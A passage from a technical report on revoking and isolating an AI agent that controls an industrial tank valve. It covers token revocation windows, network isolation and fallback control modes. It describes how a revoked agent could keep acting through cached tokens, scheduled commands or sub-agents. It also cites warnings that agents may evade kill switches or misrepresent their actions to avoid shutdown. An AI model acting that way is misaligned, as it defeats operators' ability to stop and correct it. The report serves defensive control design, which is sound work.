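Cutting at the credential is the usual method in office systems, and the details determine whether it takes two seconds or an hour. In OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework for granting access, an authorization server issues the agent an access token, a string of data that carries certain rights until it expires. For the tank, the sequence could run as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity to the authorization server with a private key.
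2. The server issues an access token valid for 300 seconds, and in some set-ups a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for the next access token.
3. The agent attaches the access token to each command.
4. The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry time, and forwards the command if both are in order.
5. Shortly before the token expires, the agent obtains a new one.

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to block step 5, by revoking its refresh token or disabling its registration. The agent then loses access when its current token expires, without any message to the gateway. This makes short-lived tokens attractive, but the agent can still act until the current one expires.

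*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines how a client can end a token early by notifying the authorization server that it no longer needs it. In the example, the client is the agent's own software, and a suspect agent should not be relied on to send that request. The plant therefore needs a command that lets an administrator revoke the token from the server's side. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool could send, but the proposal is only a draft, and the request revokes all of a user's tokens, including the engineer's own if the agent had borrowed the engineer's account.

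Revoking a token at the authorization server doesn't automatically change anything at the gateway. The token's signature and expiry time don't change, so it still passes step 4. The IETF, the body that publishes these standards, noted in an early draft that revoking self-contained tokens like this one requires time-consuming calls between servers.

With token introspection (RFC 7662), the gateway sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether it is still active. Gateways often cache this reply to save traffic, and they accept a revoked token until the cached reply expires. The authorization server may also consist of several machines. The last draft of the revocation standard, which Lodderstedt edited, allowed for a delay in which some servers have registered a revocation and others haven't.

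A system that ends a session can also notify other systems. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) defines a "session revoked" message for this purpose. The Foundation intends CAEP, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, for "human or robotic users". According to slides from the 2026 FOSDEM conference, the sender signs each message and either pushes it to the receiver or holds it until the receiver polls. A receiver that polls once a minute can learn of the revocation up to a minute late.

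The message also has no effect unless the receiver acts on it. A PLC probably can't process it, so the gateway has to be the receiver. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for such messages but doesn't require support for every use case. A plant buying a gateway should therefore ask specifically for support for the session-revoked message.

Certificate revocation takes effect more slowly. A certificate is a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a name, often for a year or more. The issuing authority revokes it by adding it to a list that other machines download at intervals, or by reporting it as revoked when they ask. A device that downloads the list once a day could accept a revoked certificate for almost a day, and a device with no route to the authority might never receive the list. Blocking the certificate on the gateway itself is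 quicker.

The strictest arrangement is to check policy on every command. The gateway checks that the agent's credential is valid and that the agent may make the requested change to a given valve at that moment. Once an operator changes the agent's policy entry to "deny", the gateway refuses its next command and all later ones, even if its token has not expired.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

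We can work out the worst case from five quantities, all in seconds:

- R is the token's remaining life when someone revokes it.
- P is the delay before every authorization server has registered the revocation.
- C is how long the gateway reuses a favourable reply.
- S is the longest that an open session can run without a new check.
- Q is the longest that a command can wait between the gateway and the valve.

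A server that hasn't registered the revocation can still give a favourable reply P seconds after the order, and the gateway can reuse it for another C seconds. The token stops working earlier if it expires first. At the last moment the agent could open a session that runs for S seconds, and the final command in that session could wait Q seconds before it moves the valve. Provided that the agent can't renew its token, the worst-case exposure is

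min(R, P + C) + S + Q

If the gateway never queries the authorization server, C has no limit and the first term is simply R. With P and Q at 2 seconds each and a fresh 300-second token, the tank's exposure would be:

| What the gateway checks | Calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the token's expiry time, on every command | 300 + 0 + 2 | 302 s |
| Introspection, reusing replies for 30 s | 32 + 0 + 2 | 34 s |
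| The same, but only when a one-hour session opens | 32 + 3,600 + 2 | About an hour |
| Introspection on every command, with no reuse | 2 + 0 + 2 | 4 s |

A 300-second token that the gateway checks only for expiry can thus outlast both the 100 seconds available for the cut and the whole 200-second budget. If revocations fall at random within a token's life, the token expires in time for the cut only about once in three.

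Shortening the token life to 30 seconds reduces the exposure to 32 seconds, but the agent then needs an authorization server that is almost always available. If the server went down for a minute once a week, the agent would lose access 52 times a year. At $20,000 for each needless cutoff, that would cost about $1 million a year.

Checking every command is a better choice for the tank. The agent sends 1,800 commands an hour, a trivial load for a server, so the gateway has little reason to reuse old replies. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a tianpan.co essay for software engineers, makes the related argument that teams should limit how long a stop order takes to spread, and set that limit shorter than the time in which each feature can do damage. All four rows of the table have a switch, which suggests that having one is poor evidence of safety.

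### What a revoked credential leaves behind

NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group concerned with software and machine identities, warns that an AI system may keep using stored credentials, open sessions, delegated permissions or queued actions after its operators believe they have stopped it. The group adds that a successful reply to a revocation request does not prove that every copy of a token is invalid, because a refresh token or a session cache may still work.

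Commands that an agent has scheduled can still run hours after its access is revoked. Suppose that at noon the agent asks the plant's scheduler to set the outlet to 30% at 2 a.m., and the operator revokes the agent's access at 1:50 a.m. Ten minutes later, the scheduler sends the command under its own identity and the gateway accepts it. If a person is operating the valve by hand by then, the level starts to rise by 2 mm per second, and the tank trips in a little over eight minutes unless the person notices.

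To prevent this, every command should carry an expiry time and the identity of the agent that originated it. The gateway should also sit after the queue and check each command just before it runs, because a check at noon, when the agent submitted the command, would have found nothing wrong.

Some agents create sub-agents to handle part of a task. If the tank's agent gives a sub-agent a ten-minute right to write to the valve, and the sub-agent's token doesn't record where that right came from, the sub-agent can keep writing to the valve for up to ten minutes after the parent is revoked. If the token names the parent, the gateway can refuse any token that descends from a revoked agent. The gateway should also stop honoring rights that the revoked agent delegated to another existing agent, but that agent should keep the rights it holds for its own work.

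If an attacker has copied the agent's private key, they can still use it from another machine after the operator blocks the agent's server, so the operator has to revoke the key as well. If the attacker has copied a password that the agent and engineers both use, all the engineers need a new one, which takes much longer than 100 seconds.

### Modbus and OPC UA

Revoking an agent's credentials works only if some machine on the route checks them, and many PLCs don't. A standard message in Modbus, an old and very common industrial protocol, contains a device number, a function code, a memory address and a value, but no field for a user or password. The PLC acts on any correctly formed command from a machine that can reach it, so only a gateway or a network block can stop the agent's commands.

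The gateway must then be the agent's only route to the PLC. If the agent's server can also reach the PLC directly, a compromised agent can bypass the gateway, so the network should let only the gateway and the operators' own stations send Modbus commands to the PLC. A firewall that recognises function codes can block only the codes that write values (code 6, for example, writes one register), so the agent can still read values and monitor the tank. Whoever adds the block should also make the firewall drop open connections, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections.

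OPC UA, a newer standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, does support authentication. A client opens a secure channel with its certificate and then starts a session under a user identity. Revoking the certificate may not end that session, because the server may not check the certificate again until the channel renews its keys. In some products, this happens only once an hour.

Breaking the connection isn't enough either, because an OPC UA session can outlive its connection for a while. This lets a client resume after a brief network fault, but a revoked agent could do the same. The reliable order is to block the agent's certificate and user identity first, so that it can't return, and then close the session on the server. Products vary in how strictly they recheck existing sessions, so a plant has to find out how its own servers behave.

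### A cut that works on site and without the agent's help

The authorization server may be in a cloud data centre hundreds of kilometres from the tank. If the connection fails, the operator may be unable to send a revocation and the gateway unable to receive one. The operator therefore needs a way to block the agent from within the site, such as a button with its own wiring to the gateway. The gateway should store the block locally, apply it whatever the authorization server replies, and keep it through a restart.

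It is harder to decide how, during an outage, the gateway should treat an agent that nobody has blocked. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a detector of repetitive loops. A spending ceiling would be of little use at the tank, because a command that closes the valve costs almost nothing to compute. The paper recommends controls that fail closed, meaning they refuse the agent when they can't complete their check. This is reasonable in an office, where an outage delays some work, but at the tank each outage would trigger a fallback.

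Failing open is worse in an attack, because anyone who could knock out the identity service could keep a compromised agent connected. A local copy of the policy avoids most of the dilemma. The gateway could use that copy to keep accepting the agent for, say, ten minutes, and then refuse it. The operator's button would still work during that time. Ten minutes is a guess, and a plant with a very good fallback could choose zero.

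The cut also has to work on an agent that ignores stop messages. Even an ordinary software fault can cause this, because a runtime that hangs while waiting for a reply may never process the message. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the switch as a separate control system outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent can't override or disable it. For the tank, this means the agent has no account on the gateway and no right to edit the gateway's policy. Once the gateway is refusing commands, the operator can still send the agent a stop message so it can save its work and close its files, but nothing should depend on the agent's response.

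### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the main official advice on these access controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and NSA, and six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published it in May 2026. It recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also advises organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

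The agencies also want a central policy check on each request. To show what can happen without one, they describe a fictional customer-support system in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component. The agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions, which corresponds to a very large C in the exposure formula, and the attacker uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions.

Some of the agencies' advice needs adapting for a plant. They recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. An agent that holds a tank level never completes its job, so its credentials have to expire after a set time instead. The agencies also recommend fail-safe settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a human, but if the tank's agent stopped, nothing would control the valve.

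The same difficulty arises with automatic restriction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call for mechanisms that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and vendors have begun to sell them. *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Microsoft controls that monitor risky agents and restrict their access. Reducing an office agent's access from write to read-only is a mild step, but doing the same to an agent that controls a valve amounts to removing it. The restriction therefore has to start the fallback at the same moment.

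The guidance's strict rules on delegation apply well to industrial control. Agents may not change their own privileges, and any delegation they start without approval needs an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. A gateway can use that record to find the sub-agents of a revoked agent. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, which is a reason not to let the agent control its own revocation.

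The guidance mainly covers agents built on language models in IT environments, and the agencies advise using such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Controlling the outlet valve of a tank that can overflow is hardly low-risk, so a plant that let a language-model agent do it would be going against this advice, however well it managed the agent's credentials. The guidance applies only by analogy to narrow reinforcement-learning controllers like the one at Yokkaichi. Neither this guidance nor the December 2025 guidance sets a time limit for ending an agent's access.

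### Do kill switches contain AI incidents?

Smith (2026) objects to the whole approach in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece of 23 November 2026, under the line "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Wing Security's *Why a “Kill Switch” for AI Agents Won’t Save You* argues for a similar view. The company regards a kill switch as a last resort, thinks that organisations relying on one as their main control are already in a weak position, and sees identity as the deeper problem.

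Much of this is right, including that a switch can't undo a command that has already done harm. But the point about identity is a reason to build the switch properly, because an operator can't cut off an agent that the plant's systems can't distinguish from an engineer. A plant can also use the command gateway for both containment, which limits what the agent can reach before anything goes wrong, and the switch, which ends the access that remains.

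The objection also does not distinguish between very different incidents. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that access can be cut at many levels, from a single network address to an entire data centre, each with its own owner. They think blocking an address or an account could stop someone who misuses a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its confines without its operator's knowledge may require several broader cuts and much more coordination. Smith's headline may well be correct for that kind of incident.

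The tank's agent is easier to cut off because its only permitted route to the valve goes through one gateway, which the plant owns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes one vendor's claim that its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but concludes that an off switch AI can't defeat won't be easy to build. The plant only has to keep the agent's commands from reaching the valve, even if the agent keeps running somewhere or tries to evade the cut.

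NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when organisations use a kill switch for AI agent governance?* argues that switching off an agent also stops the work that depends on it, and recommends narrowing the agent's access in stages. In a plant, this dependence is a reason to have a working fallback. Stages would suit a slow failure, but when the tank's outlet is closed there isn't enough time for them.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive cut that will halt the incident, and asking in advance how to verify that it worked. At the tank, the gateway's log should show that it is refusing the agent's commands, and the valve should move only in response to the standby level controller or a person. If the valve still receives commands from anywhere else, the attacker has a route besides the agent, and the operator has to close the network paths around the tank.

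## How can part of a plant's network be isolated while the process keeps running?

Revoking one agent's identity isn't enough if an attacker has other ways to reach the valve. An attacker who copied one credential may have copied others from the same place. An attacker who controls the agent's server can use any account with an open session there, or send Modbus commands, which carry no user name. It may also be unclear which agent is at fault, for instance when several share an account.

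In these cases the operator knows roughly where the trouble is, but not whose identity is behind it. Isolation closes the paths out of that part of the network, whatever identities are in use there. It also cuts off everything else in that part, so how much it disrupts depends on what the plant put there.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits, which are the controlled paths between zones. For each conduit, the plant records which machines may use it, with which protocol and in which direction, and its firewalls refuse everything else. The example plant could look like this:

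| Zone | Contents | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tank control | Level sensor, PLC with standby controller, outlet valve, panel beside the tank | Readings out; commands in from the gateway and the operator screen |
| Agent | The server that runs the agent, and nothing else | Readings in; commands out to the gateway; calls to the hosted model |
| Supervision | Operator screen, historian | Readings in; operator commands out |
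| Border zone | Copy of the historian, remote access server | Readings in from supervision; queries from the business network |

Closing a zone's border cuts every control loop that crosses it. The agent's loop crosses two borders, because readings travel to its server and commands travel back. The standby controller's loop runs from the sensor to the PLC to the valve, entirely inside the tank control zone. The operator can therefore close the agent's zone and lose only the agent's loop, as long as the standby controller takes over promptly.

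Isolating the agent's server can disrupt the process if the operator or the controllers depend on that server. If it also runs the operator screen, the operator loses sight of the process. A less obvious mistake is to route the level reading through the agent's server on its way to the PLC, perhaps because software there filters out noise. The standby controller would then lose its measurement just when it has to take over.

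The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* with seven partner agencies. The document, which appeared in January 2026, sets goals rather than minimum requirements. It recommends the zone model, and also that monitoring and analytics systems have no direct control over equipment. An agent that analyses data from the whole plant and also writes to a valve combines monitoring with control, so it's better to put the part that writes in a small zone of its own.

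Another rule is that every connection should start from inside the OT network. For example, the tank's gateway could poll the agent's server for a command every 2 seconds instead of accepting connections from it. The gateway would then need no open port facing the agent, and stopping the polling would cut the agent off.

### Three isolation strategies

The UK NCSC describes three strategies, which differ mainly in what the plant must have built beforehand.

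| Strategy | Needed beforehand | Lost during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-site isolation | A complete list of external connections and a way to cut each one | Remote support, cloud services, outside reporting |
| Isolation of one application or service | Separate zones and routes, and boundary devices that the plant can trust | That service, and whatever depends on it |
| Site isolation with hardware-enforced links | One-way hardware on the flows that must survive | All other outside connections |

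Whole-site isolation is the only choice on a flat network, where nearly any machine can reach any other. It requires the least knowledge of what the attacker has done, and it works well for an agent in a supplier's cloud. The tank's agent, however, runs on a site server, so cutting the site's external connections would leave it connected to the valve. The agent would lose access to the hosted model, but it could still send any commands it had already planned.

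The strategy also depends on suppliers. During isolation, an engineer who normally fixes the PLC remotely would have to travel to the plant, and the UK NCSC advises including contractual arrangements for such visits in the isolation plan. A company with many sites needs a second plan for isolating all of them at once, in case an attacker compromises something they share, such as an agent supplier that serves a dozen waterworks.

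Isolating one service suits the tank best. The operator closes the conduits of the agent's zone, while the historian, the screens and the other suppliers stay connected. However, the attacker may already have moved outside the zone. If commands still reach the valve after the zone is closed, the operator has to isolate more of the plant, and the time spent closing the zone counts against the same 200 seconds.

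The third strategy uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. In a typical optical diode, the sending side has only a light source and the receiving side has only a detector, so no data can travel back. An attacker or a careless engineer can reverse a firewall rule but not the direction of a diode. With an outward diode, head office and investigators can still see the tank's level and valve position while every other connection is closed.

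Because a diode carries data only one way, the sender gets no acknowledgement and can't tell whether a reading arrived. Ordinary protocols that expect a reply need extra software on both sides. The UK NCSC also warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, not the safety of its contents. It advises against pairing two diodes in opposite directions and letting software on the trusted side manage the exchange, because this effectively rebuilds a two-way connection.

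An agent outside an outward diode can't send commands to the valve, so this arrangement won't work for the tank's agent. An advisory agent can still do its job there, because it needs only the readings and a person to read its advice. Most agents in plants today are advisory, so many plants could isolate theirs permanently and never have to do it in a hurry.

### What an isolated process still needs

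A process can keep running for hours after isolation and then stop because of a service that nobody thought of as part of it.

| Dependency | What goes wrong | When | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time signal | Clocks drift apart and logs disagree | Usually after days or months | A clock on site |
| Name service | Machines can't find each other by name | When stored addresses expire | A local name server or fixed addresses |
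| Login service | People and programs can't sign in | Often at the next shift change | A separate login system for OT |
| Licence server | Software won't restart or loses functions | At the next check or restart | Licences held on site |
| Recipes and schedules | The plant has no instructions for the next batch | When the current batch ends | Local copies of the next few |
| Remote operator screens | Operators can't see or adjust the process | At once | A panel at the equipment |
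| Safety signals that cross the border | A trip fails, or occurs needlessly | At once, or in the next emergency | A dedicated wire |

Login services are a common problem when the plant network is cut off from the corporate one. Operators who are already signed in notice nothing, but those arriving for the next shift may be unable to log in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) advises against direct trust between the IT and OT login systems. Where a plant uses Microsoft's Active Directory for OT logins, the guide recommends ideally using a separate forest or domain that can work without the corporate one. This also removes a route by which an attacker with stolen office credentials could reach the plant.

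A plant like the tank's is not very sensitive to clock drift. If two clocks drift apart by 2 seconds a day, they take 150 days to reach the five-minute difference at which Active Directory refuses logins by default. Electricity grids are far more sensitive. Some protection equipment compares currents measured at both ends of a power line, and on a 50 Hz grid a timing error of one millisecond looks like a phase shift of 18 degrees, which could cause the equipment to disconnect a healthy line.

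Certificates can also expire while the plant is cut off from the authority that renews them. CISA prefers signed messages to fully encrypted ones in many control networks, partly because signed messages remain readable, so an expired certificate needn't halt communication. The same CISA guide recommends keeping licensed engineering software on site for all critical equipment. Without it, staff at an isolated plant might be unable to reload a PLC's program.

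Safety signals need the most care. Suppose the tank's trip at 3.0 m works by stopping the inflow pump, which is in a neighbouring zone, and the stop signal travels over the network. Closing the border silently removes the tank's last protection if the pump keeps running when the signal disappears, and causes a trip if the pump stops. A dedicated wire from the SIS to the pump avoids both problems.

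### Mapping the dependencies and choosing exemptions

A plant can find most of its dependencies in four steps:

1. Collect the network drawings, the firewall rules and the cause-and-effect tables that show which signal triggers which action.
2. Record the traffic at each border with equipment that only listens. CISA warns that active scanning may knock an older device offline.
3. Ask the people who run the process what would happen if each flow stopped for a minute, a shift and a week.
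4. Walk around the site looking for connections that are missing from the drawings, such as a radio link that someone added years ago.

The recording has to be long, because one week of recording has a 23% chance of catching a transfer that runs once every 30 days. A recording may also miss a backup server that other machines contact only when the main one fails. A planned disconnection is the surest way to find the connections the recording missed.

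Keeping the map up to date is easier than reconstructing it. The UK NCSC wants a business case for every new OT connection, including whether the connection makes the system rely on outside services and so makes it harder to isolate. Installing an AI agent is an obvious time to check this, since the agent may rely on a cloud model, a login service and a supplier's update server.

Some flows may have to continue during isolation. The UK NCSC allows exemptions, especially where losing a flow could create unsafe conditions or cause harm on a national scale, and wants technical controls such as diodes to protect those flows. In the tank example, the outgoing level and valve position can continue through a diode. The delivery schedule can't justify an exemption, because someone can read it out over the telephone. The stop signal to the pump doesn't need an exemption if it has its own wire.

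The agent's commands should not be exempt. More generally, incoming flows need a much stronger justification than outgoing ones, because an attacker can use incoming flows to influence the process. If an incoming flow is unavoidable, such as a pressure reading from a neighbouring company's pipeline, the PLC should reject values outside the expected range.

### Closing the path

The fastest method is usually to activate firewall rules that the plant has already written, reviewed and loaded. CISA wants every change to OT, including changes to security policies, to go through a formal review of its effects on engineering, safety, operations and maintenance. Such a review can easily take weeks, so the plant has to review its isolation rules before an incident. The review should also check the order of the rules, because many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, and a new block placed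 below an old permission won't stop traffic that the old rule allows.

As with the Modbus block, the prepared action has to end the agent's open connections. A stateful firewall keeps a list of the connections it has accepted. Many firewalls remove a connection from the list after it has been idle for about an hour, but an agent that sends a command every 2 seconds is never idle that long, so the action has to clear the agent's entries.

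Access control lists on routers and switches offer a second barrier. They check each packet on its own, so a new block applies to the next packet. The UK NCSC treats this simple filtering as the minimum between OT zones. The lists can't distinguish a command to read the level from one to move the valve, but that doesn't matter when the aim is to block all traffic.

Traffic between two machines on the same switch may never pass through a firewall. To isolate one of them, an engineer can disable its port on the switch or move the port to a quarantine network that only investigators can reach. The plant should check in advance whether the machine has another connection, such as a second network card or a wireless link, and whether several virtual machines share its port. Quarantine preserves evidence that switching the machine off would destroy, such as the programs and keys in its memory.

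Commands to firewalls and switches need a route outside the network being isolated. Otherwise, the first successful block can stop the remaining commands from getting through, and nobody can undo it remotely. CISA notes that plants may need to manage segmentation from outside the operational network, though the reasons it gives are delay and the detection of intruders.

Pulling out a cable doesn't rely on any software and is easy to verify, but someone has to walk to it. The tank's time budget leaves 100 seconds for the cut. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 140 metres in that time, with none left to open the cabinet. A switch in the control room that cuts the link electrically would be faster. Many industrial networks form a ring, which reroutes traffic within a fraction of a second if one cable breaks, so isolating a zone on a ring means cutting every link that leaves it.

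Engineers also need to know what each device does when it loses power. Some security devices installed directly in a cable "fail open", meaning that they pass all traffic when they are off. Cutting the power to one of these would connect the agent to the valve without any filtering. Other devices "fail closed" and block all traffic, which isolates the zone but also breaks any control loop that crosses the zone's boundary. These terms can confuse plant staff, because an open valve lets liquid through but an open electrical switch stops the current. An isolation procedure should say "passes traffic" or "blocks traffic" instead.

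Suppose the PLC controls the valve through a remote module, and the operator accidentally cuts the network between the PLC and the module. If the module holds the valve at 40% or closes it, the tank eventually trips, as in the earlier examples. If the module opens the valve fully, the tank empties in 400 seconds. No setting is safe for long, so the isolation plan should never close a conduit that contains the path between the PLC and the valve.

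### The limits of automatic blocking

Zero trust is an approach to security in which the system checks each request on its merits, even if it comes from a machine inside the network. In offices, this often includes software that automatically blocks suspicious machines. CISA wrote the April 2026 guide to adapting zero trust to OT with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office methods to OT across the board.

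The main concern is that isolation can itself cause harm. CISA warns that cutting operational technology (OT) systems off completely, or segmenting them aggressively, can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents or shutdowns. Automatic blocking needs a carefully limited scope for the same reason. Many controllers can't run security software, and a supplier's warranty may forbid installing it.

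The cost figures for the tank support the same conclusion. If each of the hourly monitor's roughly 100 false alarms automatically isolated a whole zone, at $200,000 each, the plant would spend $20 million on needless isolation to avert one $2 million loss. Even if a second check dismissed nine in ten false alarms, the plant would only break even.

CISA suggests "soft segmentation" as a gentler first step, but describes it only as a carefully defined demarcation point within the network. For the tank, one reasonable interpretation would be to block all traffic that can write to the PLC from outside its zone, except from the operator screen, and let readings continue. The operator could still see the process, but so could an attacker who can still read the data.

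In the guide's two examples, the right response depends on which system is compromised. If it is a safety network, shutting the process down may be the right choice because it limits the harm to financial loss. If it is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the plant may choose to keep running. In either case, CISA wants the plan to define in advance when and where to disconnect, and who may do it.

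Security staff and operators also have to agree on which functions can continue during isolation, and for how long. The dependency table helps them work out how long, because the dependency that fails soonest sets the limit. If the tank could run for a month without its licence server but nobody could sign in after the shift change, the plant could count on running in isolation for eight hours at most.

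### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by what SecurityWeek describes as a Russia-linked cybercrime group forced the company to shut down systems. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate in June that an employee had found the ransom note on the IT network shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May. The control centre began to stop the pipeline at about 5:55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles by 6:10.

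Blount said the aim was to contain the attack and keep the malware from reaching the OT network, if it hadn't done so already. CISA and the FBI said that month that they had no indication the ransomware had directly affected OT. CNN, citing people briefed on the matter, reported that the company also acted because its billing system was down and it was worried about how it would charge for fuel.

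Before Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, it brought back some smaller lines between terminals and delivery points. It also ran one larger line under manual control for a limited time, using fuel already in stock.

Colonial stopped its pipeline because it couldn't rely on isolating it from the IT network. If the company had been able to disconnect OT from IT and trust that the two were separated, it might have kept pumping, but we can't be sure, because nobody knew that morning how far the attackers had got. If CNN's account is right, the pipeline also depended on billing for commercial reasons, and recording traffic to the pumps would not have revealed this.

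### The Danish energy attacks in 2023

SektorCERT, the cyber security centre for Denmark's critical infrastructure, reported in November 2023 that attackers had compromised 22 energy companies that May through their Zyxel firewalls. On 11 May, the attackers compromised 11 companies through a flaw that Zyxel had released a fix for about two weeks earlier. A second wave of attacks followed later that month.

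To stop the attackers from using the access they had gained, several companies cut their internet connections and kept running locally, which SektorCERT calls island operation. Customers kept their heat and electricity. Forescout, a security company, later argued that the second wave was part of a mass attack on unpatched firewalls around the world and wasn't aimed at Denmark. Disconnecting was the right response whether or not the companies were specifically targeted.

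The Danish case is the more encouraging of the two because the processes kept running. But the companies were mostly small and local, and island operation would be much harder for a long pipeline with a central control room. The attackers had also compromised the devices on which a plant would activate its isolation rules. When that happens, someone has to disconnect the cable on the far side of the firewall or use a different device. The UK NCSC accepts rule changes as a way to isolate a site only if the network device is secure and up to date.

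### The US pipeline directive

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, began issuing cyber security directives in 2021 in response to the Colonial attack, according to a notice from its parent department, DHS. TSA (2022) then replaced many detailed rules with required outcomes, the first of which was network segmentation that lets OT "continue to safely operate" when IT is compromised.

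TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) requires operators to segment their networks so that a compromise of either IT or OT doesn't disrupt the other. They must list the dependencies between the two, every external connection to OT, and the boundaries of their zones. They must also have measures or manual controls to ensure that they can isolate industrial control systems when an IT incident threatens the safety and reliability of OT, and must establish who can order the isolation. Yearly exercises must test at least two of four response objectives, so an operator could go a year without practising isolation.

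The next version, 02F, took effect on 3 May 2025 and keeps all the existing requirements, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the industrial security company Dragos. TSA (2026) still listed 02F as the latest version in January 2026. The rules apply to about 100 operators, which carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas transported by pipeline in the United States.

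These requirements are binding, unlike the NCSC-led principles and the zero trust guide, but they leave operators considerable discretion. An "operational disruption" means an interruption of business critical functions, and TSA lets each operator determine what those functions need. A company could decide for itself whether it must be able to pump without billing. The 2024 text also sets no minimum time that OT must be able to run alone, so an operator that could manage four hours and one that could manage four weeks might both comply.

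The directive mainly addresses attacks that cross between IT and OT. The zone boundaries TSA requires could also confine an AI agent already inside the OT network, but only if the operator gives the agent its own zone.

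## How does control return to conventional automation without disturbing the process?

Revoking the tank agent's access, or closing the border of its zone, stops its commands but leaves the outlet valve wherever the last command put it. The time budget gives the fallback 10 seconds to take over the valve. The right fallback depends on the process, and the right starting position for the valve depends on what the agent did last.

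### Five possible fallbacks

A plant can hold the last command, move the equipment to a preset value, hand control to a standby feedback loop in the PLC, hand control to a person, or trip. Each option suits some processes and is dangerous for others.

| Fallback | Right for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | A warehouse's ventilation fans, because the air changes little in ten minutes | A fired heater whose fuel is getting richer |
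| Move to a preset value | Cooling water for a reactor that produces its own heat (valve fully open) | Disinfectant dosing, where a fixed dose becomes an overdose if the water flow drops |
| Standing feedback loop | The example tank | Neutralising acid waste, where a loop tuned for one strength of acid can swing wildly with another |
| A person | A column whose valves need adjusting every quarter of an hour | A large gas compressor, where the flow can reverse within a second or two |
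| Trip | A furnace whose burner has gone out | A drinking-water pumping station, because dirty groundwater can enter pipes that lose pressure |

Holding the last command needs no extra equipment and causes no jump, so it is a common default. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes how this default nearly burnt a fired heater at a refinery. The plant was starting up on fuel gas whose heating value varied widely. When the measured temperature went off the top of the scale, the controller switched itself to manual and held its last output, which was enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed during the busy startup. The setting was sensibly meant to prevent a broken temperature sensor, which can also read off the scale, from cutting off the fuel, but in this case the high reading was real.

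The same column warns that some newer instruments flag a reading as uncertain as soon as it passes the configured range, and that by default this also puts the loop in manual. Replacing an old instrument can therefore change a plant's fallback without anyone intending it.

A preset value suits equipment that has one clearly safe position. Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Function Blocks* describes output blocks (small control programs inside field devices) for which an engineer sets a delay and a value. If the incoming signal is still bad when the delay ends, the output either moves to that value or holds its position. For the tank, a preset of 50% balances the normal inflow. If the inflow were 50% higher, the level would rise by 2.5 mm per second, going from 2.0 m to the trip level in 400 seconds. The preset would delay the trip, but someone would still have to act to prevent it.

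The standing level controller suits the tank better because it keeps correcting the valve as conditions change. But if an attacker has falsified the level reading, the controller will respond to the same false level. A second level sensor with its own wire to the PLC would reduce this risk.

A plant can also combine the options. In the tank example, the valve holds its position for a few seconds while the PLC waits for a late command, and then the level controller takes over. An operator at the panel can take over from the controller, and the trip at 3.0 m protects the tank if everything else fails.

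### Mode shedding in advanced process control

Refineries and chemical plants faced a similar problem long before AI agents. In advanced process control, a supervisory computer uses a model of the plant to coordinate many control loops at once. In ABB's *800xA APC*, a typical case, the outputs normally go to the setpoints of ordinary PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, and the system monitors its data transfer with those controllers. If the supervisory computer fails, the PID controllers keep running and each drops to a simpler mode, a response engineers call mode shedding.

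Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes a controller built into a field instrument. The controller accepts a value from a computer, which must renew it within a set time. If the computer doesn't, the controller marks the value as bad and switches ("sheds") to a mode that an engineer chose in advance. In "Auto" it keeps controlling with its own setpoint, and in "Manual" it stops controlling and a person operates the valve.

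The choice matters for the tank because its agent writes the valve opening directly. According to *PID Function Block*, a troubleshooting page from an instrument manual, a loop that receives setpoints from a computer sheds to automatic control, but a loop that receives valve positions sheds to manual. If the agent failed, shedding to manual would leave the tank's valve frozen in place, so the engineers need to select "Shed to Auto".

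They also have to decide whether the agent may regain control automatically. Yokogawa's manual describes two versions of each option. With "normal return", the controller keeps the computer's mode as its target and goes back to it when the signal recovers. With "no return", the target changes too, so somebody has to restore the connection deliberately. Automatic return is convenient after a brief network fault, but after a suspected compromise it would give the agent control of the valve again as soon as the agent reconnected. The tank's controller should therefore use "no return".

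### What a watchdog can detect

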